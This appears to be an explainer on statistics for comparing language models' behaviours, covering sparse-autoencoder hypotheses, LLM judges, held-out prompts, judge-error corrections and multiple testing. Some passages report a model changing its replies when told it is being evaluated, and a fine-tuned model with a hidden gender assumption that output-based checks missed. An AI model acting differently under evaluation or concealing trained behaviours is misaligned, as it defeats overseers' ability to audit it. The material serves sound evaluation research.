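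The study of system prompts has a similar problem. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash "[You are being evaluated]" made detailed, step-by-step solutions to coding problems 22.3 points more common than with no system prompt. "[You are being deployed in production]" also increased step-by-step breakdowns, by 18.2 points, so much of the effect may come from adding any such message rather than from the mention of evaluation. The remaining 4 points are hard to interpret because the two rubrics are worded differently. Grading both sets of replies with the same rubric would show whether mentioning evaluation matters.

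### Testing a hypothesis on purpose-built prompts

Jiang and colleagues tested whether newer OpenAI models personify objects more during role-play. They had GPT-4o write 185 new prompts, five models answered them, and a judge graded the replies. Personification became more common from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, which personified objects in almost every reply. The researchers had picked this hypothesis because it interested them, but they tested it on new prompts, so that choice doesn't undermine the result.

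The result supports the claim that newer models personify objects more in role-play. Because every prompt asked for role-play, the result doesn't show whether role-play causes the increase or newer models personify objects more in all their writing. GPT-4o was also instructed to write prompts that encourage "immersive storytelling", so GPT-5's rate is probably higher here than in ordinary role-play chats. If newer models write longer replies, they also have more chances to include the one instance needed for a "yes".

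Jiang and colleagues included better controls in a study of Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In Tulu-3's training data, latents for maths and lists in the prompt often fired alongside a latent for hope in the answer. They read the texts and found maths problems whose answers included "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new problems, varying whether each had several parts and whether it had a character. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase when a problem had both, even in some coding problems. Single-part problems without a character triggered it less, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it. Varying the suspected triggers shows which of them matter. The phrase is also specific enough to find with a text search, without a judge.

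### Checking a judge against a text search

Markdown tables are just as easy to search for, so Kempf and colleagues could use a text search to check some of their judge's grades for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The rubric about using tables applied to 11.4% of the held-out prompts, while the text search found a 13.2-point increase in table use from the stable release to the preview.

Kempf and colleagues take the similarity between 11.4% and this increase as evidence that frequency captures real rates. The net difference, 10.6 points with a standard error of about 1.4, is a better comparison because, like the increase, it subtracts one model's share from the other's. If the search covered the same replies, the judge missed about a fifth of the increase. If it covered other replies, sampling could account for most of the gap. Either way, the judge came reasonably close on a property that is easy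 to see.

The check works less well for mathematical notation. In the text search, the share of replies with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%, or 5.9 points, while the SAE's rubric has a net difference of 10.8 points. Both figures can be right, because the rubric also covers units and precise measurements, which a reply can include without LaTeX.

### What fine-tuning changed

Kempf and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned models with their originals. One was a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma model trained to assume the user is a woman. The table shows some results on held-out prompts for hypotheses from the method without an SAE.

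| Fine-tuned model | Behaviour | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 |
| Qwen | False or unsupported information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 |
| Qwen | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | Repetitive text | 13.6% | 94.1% | 12.0 |
| Gemma | False or invented information | 26.5% | 72.0% | 11.7 |

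Harmful advice has the smallest net difference, but the evidence for that difference is strong. The judge found harmful advice on 17 of the 500 prompts and picked the fine-tuned model every time. If it had been equally likely to pick either model, that would happen about once in 130,000 attempts. Ranking behaviours by net difference would put harmful advice last, although it may be the one a safety team most needs to know about.

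The fine-tuned Qwen model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original, which complicates other comparisons. Shorter replies have less room for tables, disclaimers or offers of help, so separate rubrics for these could all show large differences caused by length. Comparing replies of similar length would help identify the behaviours that changed for another reason.

Length is unlikely to explain the extra false information, because shorter replies have less room for errors. But the judge's instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge, which it often needs to tell whether a claim is false. It can notice when a reply contradicts itself or the prompt, but a person with access to reliable sources should check the rest.

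### A trained behaviour that the grades missed

Neither of Kempf and colleagues' methods detected that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumes the user is female. The training had worked, since the model made this assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the 1,000 prompts, which came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It rated only 57 as likely to reveal an assumption about gender.

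They then drew 200 replies from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of replies. The original model's rate was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. A larger test with 513 prompts, chosen from almost 20,000, also found no significant difference. At a rate of 7%, the 57 prompts would yield about four such replies among the original 1,000, far too few to stand out.

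The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but it labelled only one as assuming a female user. For English prompts, it found this assumption more often in the original model's replies, while Gemini 3 Flash found it more often in the fine-tuned model's. With rates this low, a few inconsistent labels can determine which model seems to have the behaviour.

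Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods based on outputs can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the outputs. Adding ordinary prompts would have been a slow way to find this difference, because so few are relevant. Prompts about clothes, travel or dating would probably work better, but someone would first have to suspect that the model was making an assumption about gender.

### Why the replies should be new

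Jiang and colleagues graded the same replies in which they had found Grok-4's differences, so some of the graded differences could be due to chance. Suppose all 65,536 latents fire independently on 30% of both models' replies, so that no real differences exist. With 1,000 replies per model, the largest difference in either model's favour would still be about 9 percentage points. Chance differences in the grades should be smaller, because most real latents fire less often and so vary less, and because the judge's grades only partly follow the latent. Chance of this kind can't explain differences of 46.3 or 19.3 points, but it could explain one of 5 points.

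Kempf and colleagues first have the judge check each hypothesis on the replies that produced it. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses the judge confirms, so a low rate means that the method often generates hypotheses its own data doesn't support. Their SAE-based method, for example, aims for 40 hypotheses, but its average frequency for the Gemma comparison is based on only 15. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that the hypotheses hold for other replies, so the judge also grades replies to 500 held-out prompts to measure frequency and accuracy.

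For the two fine-tuned models, both methods had an average held-out accuracy above 87%. For the Gemini releases, average accuracy was 72.3% with the SAE and 63.4% without it, compared with 50% for guessing. So when the judge detected a difference between the two releases, it picked the expected one only about two times in three.

The 500 new WildChat prompts come from the same source as the original data, so grades on them show how often users of that kind would meet a behaviour. Grades on the 185 purpose-built role-play prompts show how models behave in one situation, and they can't be converted into a rate for ordinary use unless we know how common that situation is. Held-out prompts also have to be new. If one user sent the same request twenty times with small changes, a random split would put some versions in each set, and the test would partly repeat the original data.

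### Is a difference of 1 point real?

Some hypotheses narrowly passed Jiang and colleagues' 1-point cut-off. The difference was 1.2 points for disingenuous or sarcastic agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and 1.3 points for strange character sequences in the replies of LLaVA-1.6, a model fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B.

With two independent samples of 1,000 replies and a true rate of 30% in both, the standard error of the difference is

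$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 points. If the models don't differ at all, the measured difference will still exceed 1 point in the expected direction about 31% of the time. The cut-off is much better for rare behaviours. At a true rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and only about 5% of false hypotheses would pass.

Whether a difference of 1.2 points is convincing therefore depends on the two rates. Chance would rarely produce 12 sarcastic replies in one set of 1,000 and none in the other, but it could easily produce 312 and 300.

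The samples aren't independent, however, because the models answer the same prompts. A request to compare phones may lead both models to make a table, and a request for a poem may lead neither to make one. This shared variation cancels when we subtract one rate from the other. The formula from the paired example still applies, but $f$ is now the share of prompts on which exactly one model gets a "yes".

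If both rates are 30% and the models' grades are unrelated, that share is 42% and the standard error is again about 2.0 points. If the grades are correlated at 0.5, the share falls to 21% and the standard error to about 1.4 points. Shared prompts therefore make the test more sensitive, but a false hypothesis would still pass the 1-point cut-off about a quarter of the time. A better rule would require the difference to be at least two standard errors above zero and large enough to matter to whoever uses the result.

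This calculation needs the paired grades, not just the two rates. If researchers publish only "30% against 29%", readers can't tell how much using the same prompts for both models helped. It would be enough to publish a table counting the prompts where the behaviour appeared in both replies, in only one model's reply, and in neither.

Small test sets can detect only large differences between models. With 185 prompts and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models' rates is about 5 points if their grades are independent. The role-play test could easily distinguish a model that personifies objects half the time from one that almost always does, but not two models whose rates are 5 points apart.

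Drawing more replies to the same prompts doesn't solve this problem. The gender test had 11,400 replies per model, but they came from only 57 prompts, and 200 replies to one question about Morocco reveal little about questions on other subjects. Kempf and colleagues therefore calculate confidence intervals over prompts instead of individual replies.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Grading more replies reduces sampling error but not the judge's bias. A judge that wrongly marks 10% of replies will do so whether it grades a thousand or a million. To correct for this, researchers need to estimate how often the judge is wrong by having people grade a small random sample of the replies.

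The oldest correction comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen described it in 1978. Let $m$ be the share of replies that the judge marks "yes", $s$ the share of replies with the behaviour that it catches, and $u$ the share of replies without the behaviour that it wrongly marks. The true rate is then

$$p = \frac{m-u}{s-u}$$

This is the attenuation formula for rubrics that are too broad or too narrow, solved for the true rate and using human labels instead of the latent as the reference.

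Suppose a judge finds offers of further help in 40% of 1,000 replies from model A. People label another 200 of A's replies and find 80 with an offer and 120 without. The judge correctly marks 72 of the 80, so $s$ is 0.90, and wrongly marks 12 of the 120, so $u$ is 0.10. The corrected rate is $(0.40 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10)$, or 37.5%.

The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty, because 200 human labels give only rough estimates of $s$ and $u$. The standard error rises from 1.5 points for the judge's rate to 3.3 points for the corrected rate, which is hardly better than the 3.5 points from using the human labels alone.

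Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the judge's rate on the large sample and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the small one. In the example, people found 80 offers in the small sample and the judge marked 84, so the adjustment is $-4/200$, or $-2$ points, and the estimate is 38%. Its standard error is about 2.7 points. The gain over human labels alone grows as the judge improves, because its labels need less adjustment.

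The two methods give slightly different answers because they use the labels differently. Both assume that people labelled a random sample of replies. If people labelled only the replies on which two judges disagreed, for example, the judge would look far less accurate than it is, and the correction would be too large.

To correct a measured difference between models A and B, people should label replies from both, which gives the judge's error rates on each model. If those rates are the same, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by $s-u$, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With $s-u = 0.8$, a measured difference of 15 points would become 18.75. If the error rates differ, each model needs its own correction.

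Rare behaviours need a different sample. If 2% of replies contain harmful advice, 200 random replies will include only about four examples, which is too few to estimate $s$. The Rogan–Gladen formula can also produce a negative rate if the judge marks fewer replies "yes" in the main sample than its estimated false-positive rate predicts. People can work more efficiently by checking every reply the judge marked "yes" and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the two groups by their actual sizes.

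A correction applies only to the judge, instructions and kind of text that people checked. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that judges are sensitive to wording, so even a small edit to the prompt can make the old error rates wrong. A correction also can't fix an unclear rubric. In the Morocco example, people's labels are no better a reference than the judge's until people agree on whether "especially for women" assumes a female user.

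### Testing many rubrics at once

If a researcher tests ten false hypotheses at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. With 40 hypotheses, the chance is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of ten rubrics has to pass at the 0.5% level. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the smallest significant difference rises from about 2.8 to 4.1 points, or to 4.7 points for 40 rubrics. The increase is modest, and results such as Grok-4's are still well above these thresholds.

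The problem is much greater when a researcher tests latents directly. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a method for economists who want to know how two groups' answers to open-ended questions differ. In the paper's example, an SAE has about 10,000 latents, and 100 of them differ between the groups. Testing each latent at the 5% level would find those 100 at best, along with about 495 of the other 9,900, so roughly 83% of the discoveries would be false.

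Avoiding even one false discovery among 10,000 tests requires a very strict threshold, which would hide many real differences. Carlson instead limits the chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries, where the researcher picks $k$ in advance. With $k=5$ and a 5% limit, there is at most a 5% chance that five or more discoveries are false. This suits a search for hypotheses, since a few false leads do little harm if a judge will test them later on new replies. His proof covers only small values of $k$ and large samples, so he recommends trying the method on groups assigned at random, where any discovery must be false.

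A similar check works for rubrics when two models answer the same prompts:

1. Grade every rubric once for both models.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two models' grades on all the rubrics.
3. Calculate every difference again, divide each by its standard error, and record the largest result.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 1,000 times. A real difference counts if, after the same division, it is larger than 95% of the recorded results.

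Swapping all the grades for a prompt together preserves the overlap between rubrics. Grok-4 often offers further help and asks for more context in the same reply, so the tests for these two behaviours are related. The Bonferroni correction ignores this overlap, which makes it stricter than necessary. The check reuses the judge's existing grades, so it needs almost no extra computation.

The number of tests should include every hypothesis the judge graded on the new replies, not only those the researcher reports. Trying three wordings of a rubric and keeping the one with the largest difference counts as three tests. Researchers can keep the number of tests small by settling the wording on the first set of replies and testing only a few rubrics on the held-out set.

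A researcher can test the whole process, from the latents to the final grades, by drawing two replies to every prompt from the same model and labeling them A and B at random. Any difference that passes must be false, and if several regularly pass, the threshold should be stricter. This test can catch problems in how the SAE and the describing model produce the hypotheses, which swapping grades can't.
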